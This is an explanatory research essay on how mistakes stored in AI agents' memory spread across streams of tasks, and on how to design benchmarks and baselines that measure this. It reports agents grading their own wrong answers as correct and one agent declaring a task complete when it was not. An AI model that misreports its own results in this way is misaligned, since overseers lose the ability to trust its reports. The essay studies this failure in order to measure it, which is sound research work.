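# Measuring error propagation in agents that learn from sequential streams of tasks

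## How a stored mistake can affect later tasks

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by taking actions, such as running a database query or typing commands into a simulated house, and reading the results. The model carries nothing over from one task to the next, because its weights (the numbers it learned in training) do not change while it works. Many developers therefore add a memory store, an external collection of text or data that the agent writes to when it finishes a task and searches when it starts another. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines agent memory similarly, as a repository outside the model that links its frozen knowledge to a changing environment. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the main way agents improve from experience.

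A task stream is a sequence of tasks that one agent takes in order, carrying its memory from each to the next. The agent is supposed to improve along the way, but its memory can hold mistakes as well as successes, and it may later use a mistake from an early task as guidance. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents that write notes for their own later use. After 30 hours of experience, some scored worse than agents with no experience, and one agent's notes contained the false belief that towers must be thrown rather than placed. The claim that false notes caused the decline is only a hypothesis in that paper. Testing such a hypothesis starts with knowing how a mistake enters memory and how the agent later retrieves it.

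### One turn of the cycle

When a task arrives, the agent searches its store for the records, or entries, that look most relevant. It works on the task with those records in its prompt, the text the model reads before acting. The result is checked by a person or against tests or a known answer. If none of these is available, a language model judges it, often the same one that did the work. A write rule then determines whether the finished task enters the store. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) write this rule as a function that returns 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard"; the crudest version always returns 1.

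When an agent has no outside answer to check its work against and must grade itself, it can store mistakes as successes. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) had three models grade their own answers to factual questions. The models marked between 31% and 54% of their wrong answers as correct.

In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran an agent in ALFWorld, a household simulator that works through text commands. In one early lamp task, the lamp was on by the agent's fourth turn and a pencil lay beside it. The task ended in success only at the eighth turn, when the agent picked up the pencil, because ALFWorld requires the agent to hold the object. From this run and several other successes, a memory method called ExpeL wrongly derived the rule that a lamp task is complete once the lamp is on and the object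 is at the lamp's location, whether on the surface or in the agent's hand.

A later task was to look at a vase under the desk lamp. With the rule in its prompt, the agent switched on the lamp beside the vase, declared the task done, and failed. Without memory, it had solved the same task in all three attempts.

Lee and colleagues had frozen the store by then. In this frozen-memory run, the agent could read records but not add them, so the damage went no further than the vase task. In a task stream, it could spread. Suppose the agent grades itself by the same rule. The vase run would pass, and the write rule would store it as a successful worked example of finishing a lamp task with the object still on the desk. An agent that later had to look at a bowl under the lamp would then find two wrong records that agree.

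### How the agent finds a record

ExpeL's list of rules was short enough for the agent to read in full. A larger store has to be searched, usually by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a separate model computes from a piece of text. The model is trained so that texts with related meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how close two directions are. It is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two vector lengths. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0.

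The text used for the embedding affects which past runs an agent retrieves. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, embed the task instruction followed by up to 500 characters of the agent's first observation, so two tasks with the same goal but different starting rooms get different lists of past runs. By default, their agent retrieves up to five. The similarity score compares the tasks but does not account for whether the stored answer was right, so a wrong record of a near-identical task will outrank a correct record of a less similar one unless the designers add another filter.

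### Episodes and lessons

The pencil run and the lamp rule are different kinds of record. The run is an episode: a stored account of what the agent did on one task and how it ended. The rule is a lesson, meaning a rule, summary or skill that a model has written from one or more episodes. Luo and colleagues draw a similar line between storage, which keeps one entry for each run, and experience, which compresses many runs into a few general rules. (They put a middle stage, reflection, between the two, for runs that a model has corrected or criticised. A corrected summary of a run counts as a lesson here.)

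An episode can accurately record a bad performance, whereas a lesson can be false even when every episode behind it succeeded, as happened with the lamp rule. Runs are usually labeled only as successes or failures, so whoever writes the lesson has to guess which of a dozen actions mattered. A wrong lesson may also affect more tasks, because it is worded to apply to every lamp task, while a bad episode about a pencil is mostly retrieved for tasks that resemble it.

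A wrong lesson can also return after deletion. If an agent has acted on the lesson, the episode still shows the wrong action, and a model that later reads the episode can write the same lesson again. Wang and colleagues call this "error reproduction".

### Propagation, compounding and coincidence

Error propagation occurs when a wrong record causes an error in a later output that would otherwise have been right. Compounding is propagation in which the wrong outputs are themselves stored and cause further wrong outputs. Xiong and colleagues use "error propagation" for both. But new outputs can't enter a frozen store, so an experiment on one can show propagation but is no evidence of compounding. The vase is at least a good candidate for propagation, while the bowl would be an example of compounding.

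An agent can also repeat a mistake independently of its memory, because the same model, with the same weights, does every task in the stream. If it tends to misread "under the desk lamp", it will fail both the pencil task and the vase task even without memory. With memory, the store then contains two matching mistakes, and the earlier one was in the prompt when the agent made the later one but did not cause it. Similarity between the two records is therefore not enough to show that the first mistake caused the second, especially since Xiong and colleagues find that agents' outputs tend to resemble retrieved ones when the tasks are alike.

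In both definitions, "otherwise" refers to a run that did not take place, in which the same agent does the same task without the wrong record. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) construct this missing run in *When Errors Become Memories*, for chat assistants with long-term memory. They write two versions of one reply that differ, as nearly as possible, only in a single false statement. They then make two copies of the conversation, put a different version in each copy's memory, and let both continue. The effect at distance k is the average rate at which the error shows up k rounds later in the copy with the false memory, minus the same rate in the clean copy. They also track how the false reply can affect later rounds outside memory, by changing what the user asks next. This cannot happen in a stream with a fixed list of tasks, because the next task is the same whatever the agent answered.

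The effect has to be an average because an agent's results vary from run to run. When Lee and colleagues reran their agent without memory on tasks that it usually solved without memory, it still failed 9.7% of the time. They also collected 355 failures with memory on tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without it. A language-model judge could tie only 52% of those failures to a record that the agent had followed. The vase failure is one of the 355, and its link to a record is clear because the agent's actions match the false rule. But a single failure after three successes is weak evidence of what would have happened otherwise.

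*MemDev-Bench* (2026), a test of memory for coding agents, attributes a failure to memory only when the memory visibly shaped the failing decision or edit. This is a sensible screen, but it can still include bugs that the agent would have written without the memory.

An experimenter who removes a wrong record from the prompt can replace it with a corrected version, replace it with the next most similar record, or put nothing in its place. The size of the measured effect differs with each choice, and the differences can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

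### A model with two probabilities

A hypothetical agent retrieves one stored record at random before each task. It errs with probability a if the record is correct and with probability b if the record is wrong. It then stores every result without checking whether it is correct.

Let w be the share of wrong records in the store. The chance that the next output is wrong is a(1 − w) + bw. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, a store that is 20% wrong produces errors 28% of the time, so the wrong share climbs. A store that is half wrong produces errors 40% of the time, so the share falls. It settles where the two are equal:

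w = a(1 − w) + bw, which gives w = a / (1 − b + a)

With these numbers, the share settles at 0.2/0.6, or one third. If b rises to 0.9, so that the agent nearly always follows a wrong record, it settles at two thirds.

If the same agent errs on 30% of tasks with no stored records (a memory-off run), a correct record helps by cutting errors to 20%. But once the store settles, the agent errs on a third of tasks, so memory does net harm even in the milder case. Memory breaks even when a quarter of the stored records are wrong. Here too, the benefit of removing a wrong record depends on what replaces it. Replacing it with a correct record prevents 40 errors per hundred tasks, while deleting it prevents 30.

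The share of wrong records settles slowly. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) analyses a growing memory of this sort mathematically and finds that the distance from the resting point shrinks as a power of the ratio of memory sizes. In the present model that power is 1 − b + a. If the milder case starts with 100 correct records, the store has to reach about 1,000 on average before a quarter of its records are wrong, so an experiment that stopped after 300 tasks would show memory helping. With b = 0.9, memory stops helping much sooner, at about 220 records.

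For stores that overwrite entries instead of accumulating them, *RoMeRL* (2026) gives an upper bound of γ/(γ + λ) on the long-run share of wrong entries. Here γ is the maximum chance that an update makes a correct entry wrong, and λ is the minimum chance that it repairs a wrong one. Substituting a for γ and 1 − b for λ gives the same expression as the previous formula.

Asadolahi and colleagues measured something like a and b on a working agent, which answered the 1,534 questions of BIRD, a benchmark of database queries. Their model adds the self-grader, which passed 76% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones into the pool of trusted records. The estimated error rate was 0.32 with no wrong records among the trusted ones, and it rose with their share at a slope of 0.38. These figures predict a trusted pool that is 45% wrong. The observed figure was 42%. If wrong records had no influence on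 later answers, the same grader would have left the pool only 28% wrong. (With no grader at all, the simple formula gives 52%.)

The slope is based on the records the agent happened to retrieve, so part of it could arise because hard questions attract bad records, though it stayed positive within every band of difficulty. Even with a heavily contaminated store, the agent scored slightly higher than it did without one (54.0% versus 52.4%).

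Several things are missing from the two-probability model, and they matter:

- Retrieval is by similarity and not at random. The lamp rule does its damage on lamp tasks and leaves the kettle tasks alone, so a low overall wrong share can hide a cluster of tasks where nearly every retrieved record is wrong.
- Agents often read several records at once. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, had models answer from eight records drawn at random and append each answer to the store. The chance of copying a falsehood rose with the number of false records in view, and runs tended to finish either mostly clean or mostly false. Of 220 runs that began with nine false records in ten, only 3.6% ended in the middle range where an even spread would have put 20.6%. A single resting point describes such an agent badly. When they ranked records by embedding similarity instead,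 the share of runs that ended mostly false moved by as much as 50 percentage points.
- Write rules filter. A filter changes both the resting point and the speed of approach, for better or worse depending on what it lets through.
- Tasks and facts change. Luo and colleagues point out that outdated knowledge can still look relevant to a search, so a record that was correct on the day the agent wrote it can become a wrong one without anybody touching it.

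### Five links to measure

Five things have to happen for an initial mistake to cause damage several tasks later, and an experiment can measure each of them separately.

1. The agent stores the error. This depends on the write rule and, for lessons, on the model that turns episodes into rules.
2. A later search retrieves it. A wrong record that no search returns is harmless, however long it stays in the store.
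3. The agent follows it, and the output goes wrong where it would have been right. In the two-probability model the strength of this link is b − a, if a correct record is the comparison. *MemDoctor* (2026) shows why it needs a count of its own: after planting distorted values in an agent's memory, the study tracks separately whether each one is still stored, whether the search returns it, whether the wrong answers quote it, and how many more answers are wrong than in a control.
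4. The write rule admits the new wrong output. Freezing the store cuts the chain here, as it did for the vase.
5. A further task retrieves the second wrong record and fails because of it. From this point on, deleting the original record is no longer enough. As Wang and colleagues note, the deletion leaves in place both the episodes that the agent produced under a bad lesson's influence and any new lessons that a model has since drawn from them.

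## Building the stream of tasks

Most agent benchmarks reset the agent after each task, so it loses whatever it learned. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, calls this arrangement convenient because it makes the past irrelevant. It also makes error propagation impossible, since a mistake on task 12 cannot affect task 40 if no record of task 12 remains. Adding a memory store may not help much, because the agent has little reason to retrieve the mistake if no later task resembles task 12. Researchers who want to observe propagation therefore have to choose which tasks go into the stream, how they relate to each other, and what feedback the agent gets.

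### StreamBench and its successors

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2024), in *StreamBench*, built an early template. They took seven existing datasets, shuffled each into a fixed order and ran agents through it. Every step has four parts:

1. Input: the agent receives a task, such as a question about a database.
2. Output: it answers, with any retrieved records in its prompt.
3. Feedback: the environment returns 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not.
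4. Update: the agent changes its memory store before the next task arrives.

The streams ran from 750 tool-use requests to 2,147 database questions, and the score was average accuracy over the whole stream. Wu and colleagues compared several write rules. A method called MemPrompt stores every answer with a note on whether it was correct, while Self-StreamICL stores only correct answers. These are the average accuracies of three small models on four of the datasets:

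| Dataset | Tasks | No memory | Store everything | Store only correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD (database queries) | 1,534 | 29.6% | 32.0% | 35.3% |
| DS-1000 (Python) | 1,000 | 37.7% | 35.5% | 41.3% |
| DDXPlus (diagnosis) | 1,764 | 52.9% | 54.0% | 70.6% |
| HotpotQA (questions) | 1,500 | 48.5% | 52.6% | 54.8% |

On the Python tasks, the agent that stored everything did worse than the agent with no memory. Wrong records may not be the cause, because a fixed set of correct examples in the prompt gave an even lower score, 33.3%. Wu and colleagues tested the effect of wrong records more directly by giving the models either only correct records or only incorrect ones. Correct records consistently helped, while incorrect records lowered accuracy, sometimes to below the no-memory level, even though the prompt labeled them as incorrect.

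StreamBench was built to measure improvement, and its score is a poor measure of error propagation. An average over 1,764 diagnoses can be the same whether an agent improves steadily or improves early and declines later, and it doesn't link a particular wrong record to a later failure.

*Evo-Memory* (2025) also turned existing datasets into streams, and found that simpler memory methods got worse when they stored failed episodes alongside successful ones. More recent benchmarks focus more on how tasks relate. In *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), tasks share a hidden structure that the agent has to discover from experience. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) arranges 500 real software problems from 12 code projects to resemble ongoing development, and runs the same sequence with and without memory.

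### Length

If the stream is too short, an experiment can record the benefit of memory and miss the harm that follows. In the two-probability model, memory could help for hundreds of tasks before it began to do harm. *Hippo* (2026) reports a similar pattern in working agents. The memory methods it tested improved accuracy at first, but as the store grew, accuracy fell below the no-memory level.

The tasks in a stream need to be related as well as numerous, because a hundred related tasks give an agent more chances to repeat a stored mistake than a thousand unrelated ones.

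### How often similar tasks recur

*FinEvolveBench* (2026) calls this property "experience reusability", meaning the degree to which future tasks are expected to share structures, procedures or skills with earlier ones. Its effect on the measurement is easy to calculate for a hypothetical agent.

Suppose an agent working alone gets each task wrong with probability 0.3, independently of the others. Whenever it finds a record of the same kind of task, it copies the stored answer, which is right for the new task if it was right for the old one. For each task with an earlier match, the stored answer is wrong with probability 0.3 and the agent would have been right alone with probability 0.7, so copying causes an average of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 errors per matched task. It also prevents an average of 0.21 errors per matched task, when the record is right and the agent alone would have failed.

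| 100 tasks arranged as | Tasks with an earlier match | Original mistakes available to copy | Errors caused | Errors prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 one-off tasks and 5 pairs | 5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 pairs | 50 | 15 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 10 groups of 10 near-duplicates | 90 | 3 | 19 | 19 |

The agent copies at every opportunity in all three streams. But in the stream of mostly one-off tasks, copying causes about one error, which nobody could detect when the total number of errors normally varies by four or five from run to run. In the stream of near-duplicates it causes 19, and a researcher who reported "19 errors per hundred tasks" would be describing an agent whose work is nine-tenths repetition. Those 19 errors also come from only three original mistakes, so another run could easily give a very different number. (Average accuracy is 70% in every row, because the errors caused and prevented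 cancel out. The memory gap, meaning accuracy with memory minus accuracy without it, would be zero throughout.)

Near-duplicates exaggerate copying in another way too, because they produce more of the matching mistakes that a model would make even without memory.

Tasks that need the same method but have different correct answers are useful because copying an old answer word for word produces a visible error. *MemGUI-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, is close to this design. Its 128 tasks form 64 pairs, and the two tasks in a pair use similar apps and make similar demands but have different requirements. Pairs are enough to show propagation, but showing compounding requires at least a third related task.

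### Controlling what the agent can reuse

*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez et al., 2026) deliberately varies how much later tasks can reuse from earlier ones. In its compositional streams, earlier tasks produce partial solutions, evidence or workflows that later tasks can use, while its naive streams don't guarantee this. For example, a compositional coding stream might first ask for a function that merges overlapping date ranges, and later ask for a program that finds free days in a calendar, which could reuse that function for much of its solution.

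Wizwand's *Code Generation on CodeEval-Pro BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro and HumanEval-Pro (1st Pass)*, a web page of automatically extracted results, lists scores for the coding tasks. The exact figures may not be fully reliable, but the pattern is clear. An agent without memory scored 44.8% in both the naive and compositional streams. All seven memory designs scored lower in the naive stream, between 35.4% and 44.5%. Their scores in the compositional stream ranged from 39.6% to 66.7%.

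Ding and colleagues cite this benchmark as evidence that ordinary streams hide the harm that memory does. That is only partly right. Shu and colleagues report that naive streams can expose harm, and that their main weakness is in telling memory designs apart. The coding scores include examples of both:

- ExpRAG, which retrieves similar past episodes, lost five points in the naive stream and gained almost 18 in the compositional one. The naive stream showed the harm and concealed the benefit.
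- AWM, which stores reusable workflows, was within half a point of the no-memory agent in the naive stream. It lost five points in the compositional stream, where it had the most to reuse. Here the naive stream did conceal harm.

A memory gap near zero in a naive stream is hard to interpret. The agent may have ignored its records, or followed good and bad ones equally. In a compositional stream, the researcher knows which earlier record each later task should use, and can check whether that record was right. If the stored merging function mishandles ranges that meet on the same day, and the calendar program fails on exactly those dates, the stored function probably caused the failure. The researcher can also compare results on later tasks whose earlier part the agent solved with results on those whose earlier part it got wrong, although some of the difference will arise because tasks with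 harder parts tend to be harder overall.

Reuse can also make harm harder to see in an average. ExpRAG's 18-point gain is a net figure, so it could hide tasks that the agent failed with memory but would have solved without it. An evaluation needs to report the number of these tasks alongside the gain.

### One domain or several

A memory store that covers several domains can hurt an agent's performance even when all of its records are correct. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes a repair rule that improved results when the agent retrieved it only for the family of tasks it came from, but caused losses when retrieved for every family. This is interference rather than error propagation, because the rule was correct for its original tasks. A mixed stream can contain both, so researchers need to know how much of the loss comes from mixing alone.

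Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStream*, tested three ways of arranging the same work. They took 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks, covering app workflows, function calls, web research, expert exam questions, software repair and customer support. The settings differ in how the agent's memory is shared:

- Isolated: the agent keeps a separate store for each benchmark.
- Sequential: one store carries over through all six benchmarks, which always come in the same order.
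- Interleaved: one store serves all 300 tasks, shuffled together.

The agent never sees a correct answer. It generates its own feedback from what happened when it acted and from its own assessment of the result. Yan and colleagues measure "evolution gain", which is the memory gap under another name:

Δ = performance with accumulated memory − performance with memory always empty

They tested five memory methods on three models, each in three task orders. The table gives the average gain in percentage points.

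| Model | Accuracy without memory | Isolated | Sequential | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45.8% | −0.35 | −0.78 | −0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.6% | +2.71 | +1.98 | +2.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.9% | +1.75 | +1.05 | +0.90 |
| All three | | +1.37 | +0.75 | +0.90 |

Memory beat no memory in 34 of 45 isolated runs, and in 28 of 45 in each of the other settings. Keeping domains apart was safest on average, but the best arrangement depended on the method. ACE, which adds its lessons to a playbook in the prompt, gained 2.28 points in the isolated setting but lost 1.26 in the interleaved one. The three methods that search a store for relevant records all did best when domains were mixed.

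Yan and colleagues suggest that searching filters out lessons from the wrong domain, while ACE exposes every task to every lesson. This is plausible, but the number of lessons could also be responsible, since Claude Opus 4.7 had written 1,251 playbook entries by the end of the interleaved stream.

The losses on GPT-5.4 are the result most relevant to propagation. Yan and colleagues propose that a model that fails too often fills its memory with failed or partly correct attempts and can't learn much from them. Their experiment doesn't establish this. One method, A-Mem, raised GPT-5.4's average by three points. Each model also has only one set of no-memory scores, which is the baseline for all its comparisons. If GPT-5.4's baseline average was one point too high by chance, its average losses would disappear.

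The paper's tables give a sense of how much scores can vary by chance. In the sequential setting, the 50 app tasks come first, when the store is still empty, and they run in the same order as in the isolated setting, so the two settings are the same experiment for those tasks. Yet with one method and one task order, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 36% on them in the isolated setting and 43% in the sequential one.

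The exam questions cause a different problem. Without memory, GPT-5.4 answered only one of the 50 correctly, so memory could turn at most one correct answer wrong. With memory it averaged about 8%, which raised its overall score by roughly a point and partly hid its losses on other tasks. In *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), too, an overall gain becomes a loss when one part of the task mix is left out.

Tasks that are too easy can also mask harm. *Which Memory Operation Drives Recovery?* describes a stream of 979 tasks that switches from coding to mathematics. Memory raised coding accuracy from 39% to between 54% and 61%. After the switch, agents with and without memory soon performed alike, because the model was already good at the mathematics tasks. The coding records still in memory therefore had little chance to cause visible harm.

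Another limitation is that AgentStream's sequential setting always presents the domains in the same order, with customer support last. A decline at the end of the stream could therefore come from a deteriorating store or from something peculiar to customer support. Rotating the order of the domains would distinguish these causes.

### What feedback does to the measurement

An agent that receives true outcomes cannot mistake a failed episode for a success. If it still writes a false lesson, the error came from how it drew the lesson, as when ExpeL derived the lamp rule from successful runs. True outcomes therefore isolate errors in lesson-writing. Some records may still be unsound, since a program can pass its tests by luck, but true outcomes remove the largest source of mislabeled records.

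An agent that judges its own outcomes can also store wrong results as successes, as in the experiments of Asadolahi and colleagues. If accuracy then falls late in the stream, the cause could be false lessons, wrongly approved episodes, or both. Running the same stream once with true outcomes and once with self-judged ones helps to separate these causes. The difference in accuracy between the two runs estimates the total effect of the agent's misjudgments, including any false lessons it drew from wrongly approved episodes.

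Neither AgentStream nor StreamBench allows this comparison, because AgentStream has only self-generated feedback and StreamBench has only true feedback. StreamBench therefore does not measure what happens when an agent approves its own mistakes.

Some experiments give the agent more feedback than whether its answer was correct. *Use and Disuse* (2026) runs StreamBench tasks in streams of 150 and 300, and gives the agent a reference answer after each task. The agent can then store the right answer in place of its own wrong one. This is a reasonable way to test learning, but it corrects many errors before the agent stores them, and will understate how far they would spread in work that has no reference answers.

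The researcher should score every output against the truth, regardless of what the agent sees, and keep that score hidden from the agent. Without these scores, the researcher can't count how many wrong records the write rule admitted. Synthetic tasks make scoring easier. For example, the ARC-AGI Stream in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) has known task families and true solutions.

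### Keeping some tasks for testing

Accuracy can fall late in a stream just because the later tasks are harder. A held-out set of tasks that never enter the stream provides a fixed test. In *Memory Tax* (2026), agents gather experience on one set of tasks and then face a separate set with memory frozen. On web tasks, workflows or strategies distilled from past runs could beat simple retrieval of those runs, but on tool-use tasks several of the more elaborate methods did worse than simple retrieval.

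A single test at the end of the stream measures how useful the final memory store is, but not when it improved or deteriorated. A researcher can track these changes by saving copies of the store at several points and running the same held-out tasks against each copy. Plotting accuracy against the number of tasks completed gives a drift curve with constant test difficulty. The copies are frozen, so the test tasks cannot contaminate one another, but the agent keeps writing to memory as it works through the stream.

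### A usable stream

The following design would suit a first experiment. The numbers are a starting point and should change with the agent's error rate and the budget.

- **Tasks:** 60 families of five related tasks, plus 100 unrelated tasks, for 400 in total. Tasks in a family share a method but have different correct answers. If the agent fails 30% of first attempts, this gives about 18 original mistakes, each with four later tasks that it could affect.
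- **Difficulty:** accuracy without memory of roughly 50% to 80% in every domain, so that there are mistakes to spread and right answers to lose.
- **Domains:** two or three, mixed together with one shared store. A second version keeps a separate store for each domain, to measure interference.
- **Feedback:** one run with true outcomes and one with self-judged outcomes, on the same tasks in the same order. The researcher keeps a hidden true score for every output in both.
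- **Held-out set:** one extra task per family, which the agent attempts with frozen copies of the store from after tasks 0, 100, 200, 300 and 400.
- **Log:** the records in the prompt for every task, the output, and everything the agent then wrote to its store.

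## Comparing accuracy with memory on and off

The researcher runs the stream once with memory on and once with memory off. Plotting the memory gap between the two runs against position in the stream gives a drift curve that needs no held-out tasks. If stored mistakes are spreading, the gap should shrink as the stream goes on and may turn negative.

### Drawing the curve

1. Keep everything except memory the same in both runs, including the model, the tools and the limit on steps. Clear any files the agent leaves behind, or they will act as a second memory.
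2. Run the stream with memory on, then run the same tasks with memory off, and record a true score for every task.
3. Pair the two results for each task.
4. Cut the stream into blocks of equal length and plot the gap for each block.

Suppose that an invented stream of 400 tasks gives these results:

| Tasks | Memory off | Memory on | Memory gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 60% | 62% | +2 |
| 101–200 | 58% | 61% | +3 |
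| 201–300 | 55% | 54% | −1 |
| 301–400 | 52% | 47% | −5 |
| All 400 | 56.25% | 56.0% | −0.25 |

Accuracy falls by 15 points with memory on and by 8 points on the same tasks with memory off. The agent without memory has no stored errors to propagate, so its 8-point drop comes from harder tasks. The other 7 points are the change in the gap between the two agents, as the agent with memory goes from 2 points ahead to 5 points behind. Running only the agent with memory could lead someone to blame its memory for the whole 15-point decline.

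The overall averages mislead in the opposite direction, by hiding the effect of memory. Memory helped over the first 200 tasks and did harm over the next 200, so the averages differ by only one task in 400.

Subtracting the 8 points is valid only if harder tasks lower both agents' accuracy by the same amount, and they may not. If memory mostly helps with easy tasks, the gap between the agents will shrink as the tasks get harder, even if every record in the store is correct.

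Pairing the results by task gives information that the two accuracy percentages don't. A task is "gained" if the agent solved it only with memory on, and "lost" if the agent solved it only with memory off. The accuracy gap is the number gained minus the number lost, divided by the number of tasks. If the last block has 100 tasks, a gap of −5 percentage points could mean 5 tasks lost and none gained, or 20 lost and 15 gained. The second case has four times as many failures that a wrong record in memory might explain.

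Two recent experiments produced very different counts of gained and lost tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tests a robot-control system on 202 chains of episodes, in which an early episode reveals the right drawer and later ones add distracting records. Memory raised success from 39.1% to 74.3%, with 71 chains gained and none lost. *Delivered, Not Used* runs coding agents through 500 software problems. Its memory-on runs gained an average of 17 to 20 tasks and lost 15 to 21, depending on the setup, but two runs without memory also differed by about 18 tasks in each direction. Nearly all of the gains and losses could therefore be due to chance, so a researcher needs at least a second memory-off run before blaming memory for a lost task.

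### Cumulative, moving-window and held-out accuracy

Published curves often plot something other than accuracy by block. Cumulative accuracy is the share of all tasks so far that the agent got right. It gives a smooth line, but early successes keep propping it up. This is the invented stream again:

| After task | Cumulative, memory off | Cumulative, memory on | Cumulative gap | Gap over the last 100 tasks |
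|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60.0% | 62.0% | +2.0 | +2 |
| 200 | 59.0% | 61.5% | +2.5 | +3 |
| 300 | 57.7% | 59.0% | +1.3 | −1 |
| 400 | 56.25% | 56.0% | −0.25 | −5 |

After 300 tasks, the memory-on agent is still ahead on the cumulative measure, although it did worse than the memory-off agent on the last 100.

*MemGuard* (2026) plots cumulative averages at five points in each stream and correctly treats the no-memory curve mainly as a record of how task difficulty varies. *Use and Disuse* also reports cumulative accuracy, but after task 150 it continues only the three leading methods in each stream. This saves money, but the second half of the graph leaves out the methods that were doing worst.

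Moving-window accuracy counts only the most recent tasks, so it responds faster. *Speculate with Memory* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a window of ten household tasks. In the system it describes, a small model guesses the next step while the main agent waits, and a correct guess saves time. Over 120 tasks, the estimated time saving rose from about 28% to over 50% with memory and stayed near 28% without it. Both versions worked from the same recorded runs, so easier tasks cannot explain the rise.

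This curve does not test error propagation, though. The memory stores what the main agent actually did, so a wrong guess never enters it as correct.

Short windows are also noisy. For an agent that gets half its tasks right, accuracy over ten tasks has a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. Neighbouring windows share nine of their ten tasks, so a chance run of failures can look like a trend. *EvoDisco* (2026) describes an agent that can revise how it manages memory when its moving-average score drops far enough. In the invented stream, harder tasks alone lower accuracy by 8 percentage points, which could trigger such a revision even if memory isn't the problem.

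Measuring held-out accuracy on frozen copies of the store avoids the problem of varying task difficulty. If accuracy falls between checkpoints by more than chance would explain, the store has become less useful for the held-out tasks.

But the method misses mistakes the agent makes between checkpoints, and some studies have only one checkpoint. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026), for example, builds a memory store on 400 shopping tasks and tests it once on 4,055 others, which gives a precise final score but doesn't show how accuracy changed as the store grew.

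The choice of test tasks also affects the comparison. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, build up an agent's notes on three areas of mathematics, move on to geometry, and then retest the agent on 200 problems from the old areas. They report an average "retention gap" of 2.3%, which their method of protecting useful notes reduces to 0.7%, a difference of about three problems out of 200. A test only on geometry would have missed this loss. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) therefore separately tests new tasks, earlier tasks after later updates, and rules that have gone out of date.

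### Choosing a baseline

The memory-off run is the usual baseline, but other comparisons can narrow down what went wrong. The first row of the table below comes from the last block of the invented stream, where the memory-on agent scored 47%. The other three accuracies are also invented.

| Baseline | Accuracy | Memory-on minus baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 52% | −5 | Is the agent better off with its store than without one? |
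| Store frozen after task 100 | 56% | −9 | Did the updates after task 100 help? |
| Fixed store of correct records | 60% | −13 | How much would the agent gain from records known to be right? |
| Raw episodes only | 50% | −3 | Did turning episodes into lessons help? |

The frozen store still beats no memory by 4 points, so the early records were useful and the five-point loss came from what the agent added or changed later. *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real agent, whose accuracy fell below the no-memory level when the store kept updating itself and held steady when it was frozen. But a frozen store is also smaller than one that keeps growing, so this comparison mixes the effect of new errors with the effect of having more records to search.

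A fixed store of correct records removes the errors, but it needs about as many records as the agent's own store, on the same subjects, or the comparison has the same problem. Testing for copying requires a stricter error-free control. The nearest published example of a fixed correct store is the robot study, which includes an oracle that always supplies the right choice of drawer. The robot's own memory also led to the right choice on all 202 chains, so success was 74.3% in both conditions, and the remaining failures were not memory errors. Shuffling the records lowered success to 38.6%, about the no-memory level.

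The raw-episodes baseline tests the model that writes the lessons. It is worth including because *Memory Tax* found that elaborate methods can do worse than simple retrieval.

*Hippo* argues for another baseline, letting the agent without memory try again. Across four websites in the WebArena test, that agent succeeded on 64.3% of attempts but solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts. The Hippo method also makes eight attempts at each task, to build its memory, and its success rate per attempt on the same four sites averages 71.8%. The comparison favors retries, because somebody has to identify which of the eight attempts worked. Still, researchers proposing a memory method that uses eight times the computation should have to show that it outperforms retries using the same computation.

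### EvoLink-Bench: a gain from one kind of task

*EvoLink-Bench* runs its streams under three conditions. "Reset" clears the agent's state and files before every task, so memory is off. "Evolving" keeps both and lets the agent framework (the software around the model) revise its memory, skills or prompts after each task, if it can. "Frozen" keeps both but skips the revision.

The Frozen condition is less strict than a run with frozen memory, because files from finished tasks keep accumulating. Evolving minus Frozen is therefore meant to measure the value of the revision step alone. Evolving minus Reset is the closest figure to the memory gap.

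On 290 practical tasks, the coding framework Codex, running the model GPT-6.1 Terra, scored 59.64 points out of 100 in the Evolving condition and 56.18 in the Frozen one. This 3.46-point lead depended on 50 tasks that used D3, a library for drawing charts, on which Evolving was ahead by 28.10 points. Without those tasks, Evolving was behind by 1.68 points. On 20 tasks about predicting who survived the Titanic, it was behind by 17.50 points. Two other frameworks still scored higher in the Evolving condition without the chart tasks, but the lead shrank from 7.65 to 4.67 points in one and from 6.17 to 1.59 in the other.

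So Codex's overall gain depends on the mix of tasks, and it may not come from memory at all. On two other models, an audit found that three frameworks had no revision step switched on, which should have made Evolving and Frozen equivalent. Yet their eight Evolving-minus-Frozen differences ranged from −3.90 to +7.72 points and averaged +3.3, almost the same as Codex's gain. Seven of the eight were positive, which suggests a systematic cause rather than luck. The runs on those models used several versions of the software, which could partly explain the differences.

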